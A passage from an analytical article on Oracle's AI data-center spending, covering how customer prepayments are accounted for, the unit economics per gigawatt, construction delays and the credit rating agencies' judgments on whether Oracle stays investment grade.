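The accounting rules treat such payments as partly a sale and partly a loan. If a customer pays Oracle $100 million two years before it receives any computing, and the interest rate is 7%, Oracle records $14.5 million of interest expense over the two years, as if it had borrowed the money. When Oracle delivers the computing, it records $114.5 million of revenue, although it received only $100 million. The cash counts toward operating cash flow when it arrives.

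Dubitsky argues that if Oracle accounts for the money as a loan, it should not also present it as cash from operations. His point has some force, because operating cash flow is supposed to show how much cash a company's business produces, and Oracle will receive no further cash when it delivers the prepaid service. If customers stopped prepaying, operating cash flow would fall even if they used just as much computing. Capefearadvisors pointed out that Oracle reported no prepayments of this kind in fiscal 2024 or 2025, so investors have little history for judging whether they will continue.

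Oracle discloses the payments on their own line in the cash flow statement, so anyone can subtract them. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, gave a clean opinion on the fiscal 2026 accounts, which included the first $4.6 billion. Customers pay the money in exchange for a service, which normally makes a receipt part of operations, and Oracle owes them computing rather than cash. In its June results, Oracle said that prepaid and customer-supplied hardware "substantially reduces the amount of capital Oracle must raise".

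Oracle's own figures partly support Dubitsky, though. To calculate its "net cash outlay" on capex, Oracle subtracts both prepayments and the short-term financing that equipment manufacturers provide. It therefore treats prepayments as a way to fund equipment, much as Dubitsky does. Oracle's classification in the cash flow statement seems correct under the rules, but operating cash flow without prepayments is the better guide to how much the business earns.

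Prepayments also carry different risks from a bond. If a customer failed after prepaying, Oracle could keep at least part of the cash, whereas it would still have to repay a bond in full. But the customer might demand its money back if Oracle delivered a site late or not at all, and Oracle would already have spent that money on chips.

The dispute affects cash flow measures much more than leverage. Counting all $16.0 billion of prepayments received by August as debt would raise Oracle's leverage ratio after the November sale from 4.0 to about 4.5. Some of that money no longer counts as debt, because Oracle has begun to deliver what customers paid for. The effect on EBITDA is small because EBITDA depends on revenue and costs, not on when cash arrives. Over time, the financing rules will make EBITDA look slightly better, because it includes the extra revenue but excludes the matching interest.

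Moody's appears to have counted the prepayments in free cash flow, as Oracle did. It put free cash flow for the twelve months to August 2026 at minus $35 billion, compared with Oracle's figure of minus $28.7 billion. Oracle's $5.9 billion in dividends accounts for nearly all of the difference. If Moody's had also subtracted the prepayments, its figure would have been about minus $51 billion.

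## Will the data centers earn more than they cost?

Oracle can pay its debts and leases only if its data centers earn more than they cost to equip and run. They should do so comfortably by Oracle's own figures, as long as they open on time and customers keep renting their chips for about six years. Magouyrk's one-gigawatt example has the most detailed figures for checking this.

### One gigawatt, year by year

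The table spreads each cost in the example evenly over the six years, including the $570 million that Oracle spends before it receives any rent.

| | Per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from the customer | $10.0 billion | $60.0 billion |
| Land, building and power | $2.3 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Depreciation of chips and other equipment | $4.2 billion | $25.3 billion |
| Profit before interest and tax | $3.5 billion | $21.0 billion |

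Oracle does not separate the lease from the electricity. A gigawatt running at full power uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $440 million at 5 cents each. That leaves roughly $1.8 billion a year for the lease. Oracle's signed lease commitments come to about $14.6 billion a year, or a slightly higher $2.1 billion per gigawatt if they cover the seven gigawatts Oracle plans to add. At that rent, the six-year profit would be about $1.5 billion lower.

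The rent is harder to check. The figures in Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and Oracle’s $300B Stargate Deal* (2025) put OpenAI's contract at $67 billion per gigawatt. If Oracle's costs were the same as in the example, its margin would be about 42%, above the 30% to 40% it says it earns on AI infrastructure. The reported terms may be incomplete, or OpenAI's capacity may cost more to provide than the capacity in the example.

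### Chip life, delays and interest

After paying for the building and power, Oracle keeps about $7.7 billion of each year's rent. Suppose it spends the whole $25.35 billion for equipment at the start. Its yearly return is then the rate r at which six years of that income are worth exactly what the equipment cost:

25.35 = 7.725/(1 + r) + 7.725/(1 + r)² + … + 7.725/(1 + r)⁶

The answer is 20.5%, before interest and tax. The next table changes how long the chips earn rent and when they start.

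| Case | Profit before interest and tax | Gross margin | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips earn for six years (Oracle's example) | $21.0 billion | 35% | 20.5% |
| Chips earn for five years | $13.3 billion | 27% | 15.9% |
| Chips earn for four years | $5.6 billion | 14% | 8.4% |
| Chips earn for eight years, the last two at half price | $26.5 billion | 38% | 22.5% |
| Chips sit idle for a year, then earn for six | $21.0 billion | 35% | 15.1% |
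| Chips sit idle for a year, then earn for five | $13.3 billion | 27% | 11.4% |

Nearly all of Oracle's profit comes from the second half of the contract, after it has recovered the price of the equipment. The shorter cases also overstate Oracle's returns, because they assume that it stops paying for the building when the chips stop generating revenue, but its leases run much longer than that.

A six-year contract protects Oracle if faster chips come out, because the customer still owes the agreed rent. It doesn't protect Oracle if the equipment breaks down or the customer stops paying. Any rent after the sixth year is extra income. The prices Oracle got for its four-year-old chips when it renewed contracts in the summer of 2026 suggest that it may earn some rent after that point, though those renewals took place during a shortage.

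Interest affects the profit less than how long the chips last. If Oracle borrowed the full price of the equipment and repaid it in equal parts over six years, interest would reduce the profit by $4.8 billion at February's rate for comparable notes, about 5.4%, and by $6.9 billion at November's 7.8%. Each extra percentage point would cost about $0.9 billion. If the chips earned rent for one year less, Oracle would lose $7.7 billion, almost four times the extra interest from the rise in rates.

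Higher rates leave less room for other mistakes. If the chips earned money for only four years and Oracle repaid the debt over that time, it would keep about $2.1 billion after interest at February's rates but only $0.6 billion at November's. But Oracle's actual notes fall due all at once. Leaving the full amount outstanding for six years would raise the interest to $8.2 billion at February's rates or $11.8 billion at November's, unless Oracle used the rent to avoid borrowing elsewhere.

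### What a return "in the high 20s" means

On the June 2026 earnings call, Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked how investors should judge returns during the buildout. Maxson replied that Oracle's large projects earn a return on invested capital "in the high 20s" once they reach full revenue, according to moomoo. She called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation that divides after-tax operating profit plus depreciation by the full price of the equipment.

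Magouyrk's example gives the same result. After tax at the US federal rate of 21%, the yearly profit of $3.5 billion falls to about $2.8 billion. Adding back $4.2 billion of depreciation gives $7.0 billion, or 28% of the equipment's price. Her claim is therefore consistent with the margins Oracle announced in 2025, but it isn't separate evidence for them.

The figure is also easy to misread because it includes depreciation, which is mostly Oracle getting its own money back. A site that made no profit would still have a figure of 17%, since Oracle would recover a sixth of the equipment's price each year. Across Oracle's range of AI margins, from 30% to 40%, the figure rises only from 26% to 29%. Solving for r with the after-tax income gives a yearly return of about 17%, which is the better number to compare with an interest rate and is still well above what Oracle pays to borrow.

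Maxson's measure leaves out the months before a site earns its full rent and any gap between customers. It also excludes any gain from chips that outlast their first contract, a possibility she mentioned. She expected even higher returns when customers supply their own hardware, which is almost certain because Oracle then has little money invested.

### Margins so far

Oracle said its gross margin on the AI capacity it had delivered was about 32% in the quarter to February 2026. This is within the range it promised but below the 35% in the example. At 32%, a gigawatt would earn $19.2 billion over six years instead of $21 billion.

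In its October 2025 report *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*, CreditSights thought the margins Oracle presented were better than expected and addressed the market's worries about profitability. But those margins were Oracle's own figures, and its published accounts do not show AI rentals separately.

The accounts do show a sharp fall in Oracle's overall gross margin. In the quarter to May 2026, revenue rose 20.6% from a year earlier while gross profit rose only 4.7%, according to opencapital.sh's *Oracle ORCL Q4 2026 Annual earnings* (2026). That implies gross margin fell from about 70% to 61%. Oracle kept only about 16 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as gross profit. If all the new revenue had earned a 32% gross margin, gross profit would have been about $0.5 billion higher.

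Start-up costs could account for most of that gap, because they are $570 million per gigawatt in the example and Oracle was preparing to hand over 0.85 gigawatts in the following quarter. TipRanks reported that Magouyrk had warned investors about this effect in 2025, saying Oracle was building 10 or 20 such projects at once and some would be starting up while others produced cash. Declining sales of high-margin software probably contributed too. So the 16 cents isn't proof that finished sites earn less than Oracle says, but Oracle will keep paying start-up costs as long as it keeps opening sites.

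Maxson told analysts in June that gross margin would "step down" again in fiscal 2027, as The Star's *Oracle’s AI spending for 2026 exceeds forecast* reported. Part of the reason is that OCI, which has lower margins, is becoming a larger share of Oracle's revenue. Suppose Oracle's other businesses earn a gross margin of 80% on $50 billion of revenue, and OCI earns 35%. If OCI's revenue doubles from $18 billion to $36 billion, the overall margin falls from 68% to 61%, even though neither business's margin has changed.

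In September, Maxson said that investors could reasonably expect gross margin to flatten over the next couple of years, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. She preferred to watch operating margin, which also counts research and sales costs, because infrastructure needs less of both than software does. Oracle's adjusted operating margin stayed at about 42% in the quarter to August, but the job cuts helped keep it there, and Oracle can't repeat those savings every year. Magouyrk said on the same call that the 30% to 40% margin range for AI still held despite higher component prices.

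### Building on schedule

Oracle delivered about 0.9 gigawatts over the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, 0.3 in the fourth and 0.85 in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. It plans to add seven gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2028. To do so, it must average between 0.9 and 1.0 gigawatts a quarter for the seven quarters from September 2026, depending on whether the plan includes the 0.85 already delivered in fiscal 2027. Either average is higher than its best quarter so far.

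Oracle's largest campuses are at very different stages. The contract and delivery dates below come from the summary it published in June 2026 and from that month's call.

| Campus | Oracle signed the contract | Deliveries begin | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | before the other four | already under way | 618 megawatts, or 75%, delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | first half of 2027 | 115 megawatts of power available by June, a month early |
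| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | September 2025 | first half of 2027 | still needed an air permit in September |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | September 2025 | second half of 2027 | power supply still under discussion in September |
| Saline, Michigan | October 2025 | second half of 2027 | core network due by the end of 2026 |

Under the schedule Oracle gave in June, it was due to deliver the remaining capacity at Abilene, about 206 megawatts, by the end of November 2026. Its results on 14 December should show whether it did. The first Vera Rubin systems at Shackelford were also due before the date in the table.

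Oracle counts each of these sites as roughly a gigawatt, so the four that had not opened by September would supply only about four of the seven gigawatts. The rest must come from smaller or less publicized projects. Oracle has some record of completing such projects, since more than half of the GPUs it delivered in the quarter to August went to sites other than Abilene.

New sites are unlikely to fill a gap in time. For each of the four newer campuses, Oracle allowed roughly one and a half to two years between signing and first delivery. On that timetable, a site signed in December 2026 would start delivering in mid-2028 at the earliest, after the end of fiscal 2028.

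### Who pays when a site is late

Oracle said in December 2025 that it pays no rent until a site and its utilities are ready, so the developer should bear much of the cost of a construction delay. If Oracle has not yet bought the chips, a delay loses it little money, because most of its costs start later along with the customer's rent.

Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus, seems to work differently. In September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the site's developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, because of possible delays in securing power. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the contract made Oracle responsible for power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). The same person said that Oracle was paying the project's debt costs, was already paying Blue Owl a reduced rent during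 development, and could not end the lease under any circumstances.

This seems inconsistent with Oracle's general statement in December 2025. Jupiter's terms may be unusual because Oracle plans to generate electricity on the site rather than take it from the grid. If other leases contain similar terms, late sites will cost Oracle more than that statement implies.

The notice saves Oracle little. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns 9% a year on it during development and around 11% after completion. Keeping the lower rate for an extra year would save Oracle roughly $60 million. If Oracle also pays the interest on the $18 billion project loan, each percentage point of interest costs it $180 million a year, whether or not the site is open. A one-year delay to one gigawatt would postpone $10 billion of rent from the customer.

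*Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026) reported that officials had delayed permits the project needed for its power supply. The fuel cells also need a steady supply of natural gas, and the pipeline plan had run into trouble, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Wheatley gave the campus's planned size as 2.45 gigawatts, far more than the one gigawatt Oracle usually mentions, so a long delay might postpone more than $10 billion a year.

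Oracle said that Jupiter remained on schedule, and Blue Owl said that the notice did not change the project's financial commitments. Oracle may have sent the notice as a precaution, since a company can lose its protection under such a clause if it waits too long. The shares still fell about 4% that day. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Barron's that similar problems might spread to other companies but would affect Oracle more because it had "the most tenuous of cash positions" among the large hyperscalers.

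Chips are the most expensive equipment to leave idle. If Oracle has already bought a gigawatt's worth, a year's interest at November's rates is about $2.0 billion. The larger risk is that the chips age before they earn anything, which in the earlier table cuts the yearly return from 20.5% to as little as 11.4%. Oracle can limit this by sending the equipment to another site that is ready. If a customer has prepaid for or supplied the chips, the customer bears much of the cost instead, at least at first.

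### What the October targets assume

At its investor day on 28 October 2026, Oracle (2026) forecast revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, with an adjusted operating margin of at least 40%. 财联社 reported that the revenue target was unchanged from a year earlier, though some analysts had thought Oracle might raise it.

Positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028 looks like the hardest of Oracle's October targets to meet. If Oracle kept spending at its planned fiscal 2027 rate, capex would be at least $45 billion in that half-year, and operating cash flow would have to exceed that. Excluding prepayments, operating cash flow averaged $15.5 billion per half-year in the twelve months to August 2026. The new sites should close much of this gap, but Oracle's data centers will pass ten gigawatts only at the end of the target half-year.

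Oracle probably needs either capex to fall during the year or suppliers and customers to help more. Some of this help could improve free cash flow without making the business more profitable. For example, if Oracle pays a supplier over several years, it may be able to report the payments as debt repayments, which free cash flow excludes.

Oracle's target of at least $30 billion in free cash flow for fiscal 2029 is easier to reconcile with Magouyrk's example. Ten gigawatts running all year would produce about $77 billion after building and power costs. Oracle's operations also generated about $21 billion in cash in fiscal 2025, before most of the AI sites opened. After roughly $7 billion for tax on the new sites and $3 billion for the interest Oracle has added since then, about $88 billion would remain. Oracle could then spend $58 billion on capex and still reach its target.

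That would be more than a third below fiscal 2027, but still enough to equip two more gigawatts. The estimate is generous because it treats every site as full and doesn't account for the rent that some customers have prepaid. If two of the ten gigawatts opened six months into the year, Oracle would have $7.7 billion less.

Nearly all of Oracle's growth through fiscal 2030 has to come from OCI. Magouyrk forecast OCI revenue of $166 billion that year, about nine times the fiscal 2026 total. If OCI reaches that, Oracle's other businesses would need to grow by less than 5% a year. The profit target is $90 billion, a 40% operating margin on $225 billion of revenue, and it is achievable if OCI earns good margins. If OCI's margin is 35%, it would supply $58 billion, and the other businesses would have to earn $32 billion on $59 billion of revenue, which is demanding. If OCI's margin is 40%, they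 would need to earn only about $24 billion.

The amount of capacity is a bigger problem. At $10 billion per gigawatt, ten gigawatts would bring in $100 billion. Even if OCI's ordinary corporate business tripled from its fiscal 2025 total, reaching $30 billion, Oracle would be $36 billion short of the OCI forecast. To make up the difference, it would have to fill three or four more gigawatts after fiscal 2028 or charge more than in Magouyrk's example. OpenAI's contract reportedly averages about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, and at that price ten gigawatts would nearly close the gap.

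If customers supplied their own chips, Oracle could reach its cash target more easily, but its revenue target would be harder to reach. It would cost Oracle about $100 billion to equip four more gigawatts itself. With customers' hardware, Oracle would avoid most of that spending, but each gigawatt would bring in only about $3.6 billion a year. Adding $36 billion of annual revenue that way would take ten more gigawatts, as much as Oracle expects to have in total by the end of fiscal 2028.

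## Can Oracle stay investment grade?

In early December 2026 all three main rating agencies still rated Oracle investment grade. S&P had it only one step above junk, and Moody's and Fitch had it two steps above. Oracle will probably stay investment grade if its data centers open on time and OpenAI pays, but S&P's forecasts leave very little room for either to go wrong.

### The ratings since mid-2025

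An agency's outlook indicates which way it may move the rating over the next year or two. The table lists each agency's decisions on Oracle's long-term debt.

| Date | Agency | Rating | Outlook | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | S&P | BBB | Negative | Lowered the outlook |
| 28 July 2025 | Moody's | Baa2 | Negative | Lowered the outlook |
| 13 October 2025 | Fitch | BBB | Stable | No change |
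| February 2026 | S&P | BBB | Negative | No change |
| February 2026 | Moody's | Baa2 | Negative | No change |
| February 2026 | Fitch | BBB | Stable | No change |
| 9 July 2026 | S&P | BBB- | Stable | Cut the rating by one step |
| 2 November 2026 | Moody's | Baa2 | Negative | No change |
| 2 November 2026 | Fitch | BBB | Stable | No change |

S&P and Moody's changed their outlooks on Oracle to negative before it reported its giant contracts in September 2025. Moody's already expected the AI business to bring "significant negative free cash flow and liability growth" (*Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion*, 2025). At the time, S&P forecast capex of nearly $27 billion and free cash flow of about $1 billion for fiscal 2026, but Oracle spent $55.7 billion and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion.

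Rating agencies had downgraded Oracle over its borrowing before. Fitch and Moody's both cut its rating in March 2021, when it sold $15 billion of bonds. Fitch had expected Oracle to pay off debt as it fell due and called the sale a "deviation", according to *Oracle sells US$15bil of debt, drawing two credit rating cuts* (The Star, 2021). S&P lowered Oracle from BBB+ to BBB when it bought Cerner in June 2022 (*Oracle Corp. Rating Lowered To 'BBB'*, S&P Global Ratings, 2022), and Fitch made the same cut that November (*Fitch Downgrades Oracle's IDR to 'BBB'; Outlook Negative; Rating Watch Resolved*, Fitch Ratings, 2022). Oracle therefore began the AI buildout closer to a junk rating than it had been five years earlier.

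### How the agencies judged the February plan

All three agencies expected Oracle to borrow more, and none changed its rating when the company announced the raise. The equity half helped, and a senior banker on the deal told IFR that it "draws a line" for leverage and ratings.

Equity helps a company's credit rating mainly because agencies don't count it as debt. They can also exclude most or all of Oracle's preferred stock from debt, because it must convert into common shares and Oracle can skip the dividends without defaulting.

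If Oracle's EBITDA in fiscal 2027 is $45 billion, half its forecast revenue, raising $25 billion from shareholders instead of lenders would keep its ratio of debt to EBITDA about 0.6 lower. Most of that reduction comes from the common shares. Counting all $5 billion of preferred stock as debt would raise the ratio by only 0.1. The rating agencies therefore had to trust Oracle to carry out its common share program, under which it had sold no shares in February.

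Moody's valued the size and profitability of Oracle's software business but wrote that among companies building AI infrastructure "none are as leveraged or cash flow negative as Oracle", Ranganathan reports in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. Moody's kept its negative outlook and was willing to accept a leverage ratio of almost 5 for a time.

Fitch gave more weight to the customer contracts behind the spending and expected Oracle to pay for it with both debt and equity. In February, it said it would take negative rating action if leverage stayed above 3.5, or above 4 with rent included. Fitch had already forecast in October 2025 that leverage would approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 and then fall, according to *Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments*.

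S&P's limit for a BBB rating was 4. Dubitsky warned in December 2025 that Oracle might become the largest fallen angel in history, and later wrote that S&P had acknowledged loosening its downgrade trigger.

### Why S&P cut the rating in July

By July S&P had lowered its forecast of Oracle's fiscal 2027 leverage from 4.8 to about 4.5, but it cut the rating anyway. Both forecasts were above its limit of 4. S&P could no longer easily treat the excess as temporary, because it expected leverage to stay above 4 for two years, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026).

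In June, Oracle forecast capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, compared with the $60 billion S&P had expected. S&P attributed most of the increase to more expensive components and new contracts. It raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for the year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, even with customer prepayments. S&P said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required", in a report quoted by PPC Land.

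With EBITDA of $45 billion, the extra $18 billion of deficit would raise leverage by 0.4, while the $25 billion of equity would lower it by almost 0.6. Together, they account for about half of the improvement in S&P's forecast. The rest may reflect higher expected earnings. Without the equity, S&P's forecast would probably have been about 5, so the February plan may have prevented a deeper cut to Oracle's rating.

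S&P also saw risk in Oracle's changing revenue mix. OCI brought in 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expected that share to reach almost 60% by fiscal 2028. S&P considered the AI business riskier than software and described its economics as opaque.

OpenAI made this shift riskier. In a passage that Dubitsky quotes, S&P wrote that OpenAI could supply more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028 and a larger share by fiscal 2030. S&P tracks OpenAI's spending commitments to data center operators and chip makers as a rough sign of OpenAI's prospects. This measure is awkward because larger commitments may mean that OpenAI expects to grow, but they also leave it with more bills to pay.

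S&P also saw growing competition among companies that rent out AI chips. SpaceX had begun leasing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and Meta might do the same. PPC Land noted that SpaceX's deal with Anthropic was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. If customers come to expect such short terms, Oracle will find it harder to replace a contract like OpenAI's.

PPC Land also wrote that S&P adds $260 billion of future leases and $13 billion of purchase obligations, mostly for power, to Oracle's debt. S&P's leverage ratio can't include the full $273 billion, which alone is about six times EBITDA of $45 billion. S&P more likely considers these commitments separately, as a reason for caution.

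### How little room is left

S&P gave the lower rating a stable outlook because it expected Oracle's profits to improve as data centers opened. It said it could cut the rating again, to junk, if leverage stayed above 4.5, if it saw no clear path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, or if its view of Oracle's AI strategy or the AI industry worsened. An upgrade would require leverage of around 3.5, and S&P thought that unlikely within two years.

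Andrew Chang, S&P's analyst, expected Oracle's leverage to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA. He told Ranganathan that S&P could cut the rating if Oracle "sustains leverage exceeding 4.5 times". Leverage would pass 4.5 if debt were about 2.3% higher than forecast, or EBITDA about 2.2% lower. Errors of that size are very likely, since S&P had recently raised its capex forecast by more than half. But because the threshold applies to sustained leverage, Oracle could keep its rating through a few bad quarters if S&P still expected the new sites to bring leverage down.

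S&P also expected Oracle to sell more stock after 2026 if its finances weakened enough to threaten the rating. But Oracle has already used up its October fundraising cap, so selling more stock would exceed the cap.

Oracle could afford to defend its rating by issuing equity if the earnings shortfall were small. Suppose EBITDA came in 10% below $45 billion and debt matched the level implied by S&P's peak leverage ratio. Oracle would need about $16 billion of equity to bring leverage back to 4.5 times EBITDA. At the closing price of $107.18 on 2 December, it would have to issue about 147 million shares, increasing the share count by 4.7%. But if OpenAI's troubles had caused the shortfall, the share price would probably be much lower.

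### Why Moody's and Fitch did not follow

Lindsay Tyler of Morgan Stanley said in late July that a second agency might cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating by the end of the year. Neither of the other two agencies had done so by early December, though both reviewed Oracle on 2 November, the day of its latest fundraising.

Moody's attributed its negative outlook to the buildout's huge cost, uncertainty about financing and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, according to Eastmoney. It noted that Oracle expected its cash and the new money to last until the buildout could pay for itself in fiscal 2029.

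Fitch was less worried and considered Oracle's financial flexibility adequate, with more than $37 billion of cash and securities and another $20 billion to come, according to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). Fitch expected Oracle to refinance the roughly $10 billion of debt due in fiscal 2028. It forecast clearly positive free cash flow in fiscal 2029, with revenue above $180 billion, more than two and a half times the fiscal 2026 total. It also expected capex to fall considerably in fiscal 2029 and 2030.

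The agencies can reach different ratings from the same accounts partly because they measure leverage differently. For May 2026, Ranganathan gives a leverage ratio of 4.3 based on Oracle's reported numbers, while Chang's estimate was 3.6. Each agency also sets its limits to suit its own measure, so Fitch's limit of 3.5 is not directly comparable with S&P's 4.5.

Agencies must also decide how long a company may stay over a limit. Oracle's leverage was near or above 3.5 by most measures in November, so Fitch's stable outlook makes sense only if it expects leverage to fall soon. S&P was also willing to wait, but at a lower rating, because it thought the AI business was less dependable than the software business. Fitch put more weight on whether Oracle had enough money to get through the next two years.

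The rating agencies disagree less than their actions suggest. S&P and Fitch both expect free cash flow to turn positive by fiscal 2029. If Moody's acted on its negative outlook and cut by one step, its rating would match S&P's. Critics suspect the agencies of leniency because borrowers normally pay for their ratings, but this applies to all three and can't explain why only S&P moved.

### Do S&P's own numbers support the rating?

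Some critics think even BBB- is too high. Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026) that S&P's forecasts contradict its rating. He wrote that S&P expected Oracle's revenue to rise 239% and its debt to rise 412% between 2022 and 2028, while free cash flow would fall 32% and be negative for three years in between.

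S&P had conceded much of this on a call on 13 July. It described Oracle and SpaceX as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade" and said that Oracle's current credit measures were not those of an investment-grade company. It kept the rating to give Oracle time to prove its business, because it thought the company "should be harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts".

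Koharki's sharpest point is that S&P forecast interest costs to rise 271% over the period, much less than debt. For both forecasts to hold, Oracle's average interest rate would have to fall by about 28%. Oracle paid an average of 7.77% on its November notes, far more than in February, so a real fall is hard to believe.

There may be innocent explanations. A company whose debt grows from $150 billion to $200 billion during a year pays interest on roughly $175 billion, so dividing that interest by year-end debt makes its rate look an eighth lower. S&P also counts leases as debt, but its interest figure may leave out the rent on ordinary leases, which companies record as an operating cost. If neither explanation applied and the average rate stayed level, interest would be 38% higher than S&P forecast. Oracle's operating profit covered its interest 4.7 times in the quarter to August 2026. With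 38% more interest, the ratio would have been 3.4, which is weaker but would still let Oracle pay comfortably.

Other figures in his article support S&P's view. He reports that cash flow should grow by 400% to 450%, about as fast as debt. He presumably means operating cash flow, since he discusses free cash flow separately. If so, Oracle's ratio of debt to operating cash flow would be about the same in 2028 as in 2022, and its weakness would be how little cash remains after capex. Negative free cash flow alone doesn't rule out investment grade, since S&P Global Ratings expects it even at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which have much higher ratings than Oracle. Oracle differs from those four companies in its debt, since Ranganathan put their leverage below 1.

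Accounts of S&P's forecast differ on when Oracle's cash flow will recover. Koharki says it will turn positive in 2028. PPC Land gives 2029, and BondbloX reports a deficit of about $25 billion for fiscal 2028. The dates match if Koharki's 2028 means the fiscal year that starts in June 2028, which is Oracle's fiscal 2029. But he doesn't label the capex years this way, so he may have misread the forecast.

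S&P's patience is easiest to justify if Oracle has enough money to finish building. Oracle had $37 billion of cash and securities in August and raised $20 billion in November, for a total of $57 billion. On S&P's forecast, it would use about $37 billion of that in the rest of fiscal 2027, plus roughly $5 billion for dividends, leaving about $15 billion. In fiscal 2028 the deficit and dividends would take about $31 billion, so Oracle would be about $16 billion short even if it refinanced every bond that fell due.

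Oracle's own forecast is more optimistic, with free cash flow turning positive in late fiscal 2028. Oracle also expects help from suppliers that S&P may not have counted in July, and it could draw on its $10 billion credit line. Still, S&P expected Oracle to raise more capital over the next two to three years, which is consistent with these figures.

S&P is also waiting for a distant payoff. OpenAI's contract is due to begin in 2027, and by Magouyrk's figures Oracle would earn back the price of the equipment only around 2030. S&P is giving Oracle credit for cash in years that it can't forecast with much confidence. Koharki reports that S&P called Oracle a "show me" story with "limited visibility".

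Koharki shows that the rating depends on a forecast, which S&P admits, but he doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. BBB- seems generous but defensible while customers are paying and Oracle holds this much cash. The stable outlook is harder to defend because S&P said it was routinely "playing catch up" with Oracle's capex, and an error of little more than 2% would push leverage past its limit.

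Dubitsky goes much further, arguing that Oracle's ratings are six steps too high. His case relies on his leverage ratio of 9.3, which leaves out expected revenue from unopened data centers. He also objects that one reason S&P kept Oracle at investment grade in November was the company's "commitment to investment grade", because he thinks a promise is not enough.

But Oracle has also acted on its promise by selling $35 billion of common and preferred stock in 2026. If it had borrowed that money instead, its reported debt after the November sale would have been 5.0 times EBITDA rather than 4.0. David Brown, a portfolio manager at Neuberger Berman, which holds Oracle's bonds, told Ranganathan that Oracle had the most strained balance sheet in its sector but would manage its debts to stay investment grade. Dubitsky's criticism would be stronger if Oracle refused to sell more stock the next time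 it came close to a limit.

### What falling to junk would do

S&P would have to cut Oracle's rating only one more step to reach junk, while Moody's and Fitch would each have to cut two. Bloomberg's investment-grade index uses the middle of the three ratings, so Oracle would drop out only if a second agency also rated it junk. Some funds have stricter rules and might have to sell Oracle's bonds after the first cut to junk.

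Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in that index in July, more than any company outside finance except Amazon, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). The November notes would bring the total to about $127 billion. If investors had to sell a fifth of these bonds, they would put $25 billion on the market, as much as Oracle sold in February, but without the new equity that reassured buyers then.

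Funds that track high-yield indices would have to buy some of the bonds. But the high-yield market is much smaller than the investment-grade market, and many of its funds limit how much they hold of any one company. Oracle's longest bonds would be especially hard to sell, because most high-yield bonds fall due within about ten years and some of Oracle's run until 2066. Prices would probably drop well before the second downgrade, as investors tried to sell before the funds that would be forced to.

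A downgrade to junk would raise Oracle's costs mainly when it refinances. The interest rate on its existing fixed-rate notes would not normally rise, and a downgrade alone rarely forces a company to repay its bonds early. Oracle has about $26 billion of debt left to repay or replace by May 2030, and each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $260 million a year. Investors were already charging Oracle rates typical of junk in 2026, so the increase might be modest in a calm market. In a panic, though, a junk-rated company may be unable to sell bonds at any reasonable price.

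Ranganathan reported that the interest rate on Oracle's $10 billion credit line is also explicitly tied to its credit rating, as is $14 billion of debt for a data center campus in Michigan. Oracle had drawn nothing on the credit line by the end of May, so a higher interest rate would cost it little until it borrowed. Shortly before the July cut, Oracle warned investors that a downgrade could affect the terms of long-term commitments, including its data center leases.

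The July cut has already made short-term borrowing harder. S&P lowered its rating on Oracle's commercial paper, debt that comes due within weeks or months, from A-2 to A-3. Few investors in that market buy paper rated A-3.

Oracle's credit rating also affects what it pays for electricity. Wisconsin's utility regulator requires data center companies below a certain credit rating to post collateral, in cash or lines of credit, before the utility We Energies supplies them. The rule protects other customers from having to pay for new power plants if a data center operator fails. Oracle's rating was too low even before it reached the edge of junk, and the requirement could cost it $100 million or more a year at Port Washington, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. $100 million is about 1% of the yearly rent from a one-gigawatt site in Magouyrk's example.

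Oracle sued to overturn the requirement, and We Energies itself told the regulator that the rule was too cautious. A lawyer for the state's Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, replied that an investment-grade rating "provides little advance warning of financial difficulties that may worsen rapidly". If regulators elsewhere adopted similar rules, a junk rating would raise Oracle's costs at more of its sites.

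A downgrade to junk might do the most damage to the data centers Oracle has not yet leased. Developers can borrow cheaply because banks trust Oracle to pay its rent, which is why Dubitsky describes OpenAI as in effect renting Oracle's rating. If Oracle were rated junk, developers would pay more for their loans and try to pass the cost on, or find no lender at all. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Blue Owl had backed out of funding a $10 billion Oracle project over worries about Oracle's debt and spending. Blue Owl said Oracle's debt had nothing to do with its decision.

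Junk-rated companies often borrow by pledging property as security. Oracle could not pledge most of its data centers, because it rents them, as David Gonzales of Moody's pointed out to Ranganathan. It could pledge the chips it owns, but they lose value quickly, and the lenders would have a claim on them ahead of Oracle's existing noteholders.

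## Does Oracle's case tell us about the whole AI buildout?

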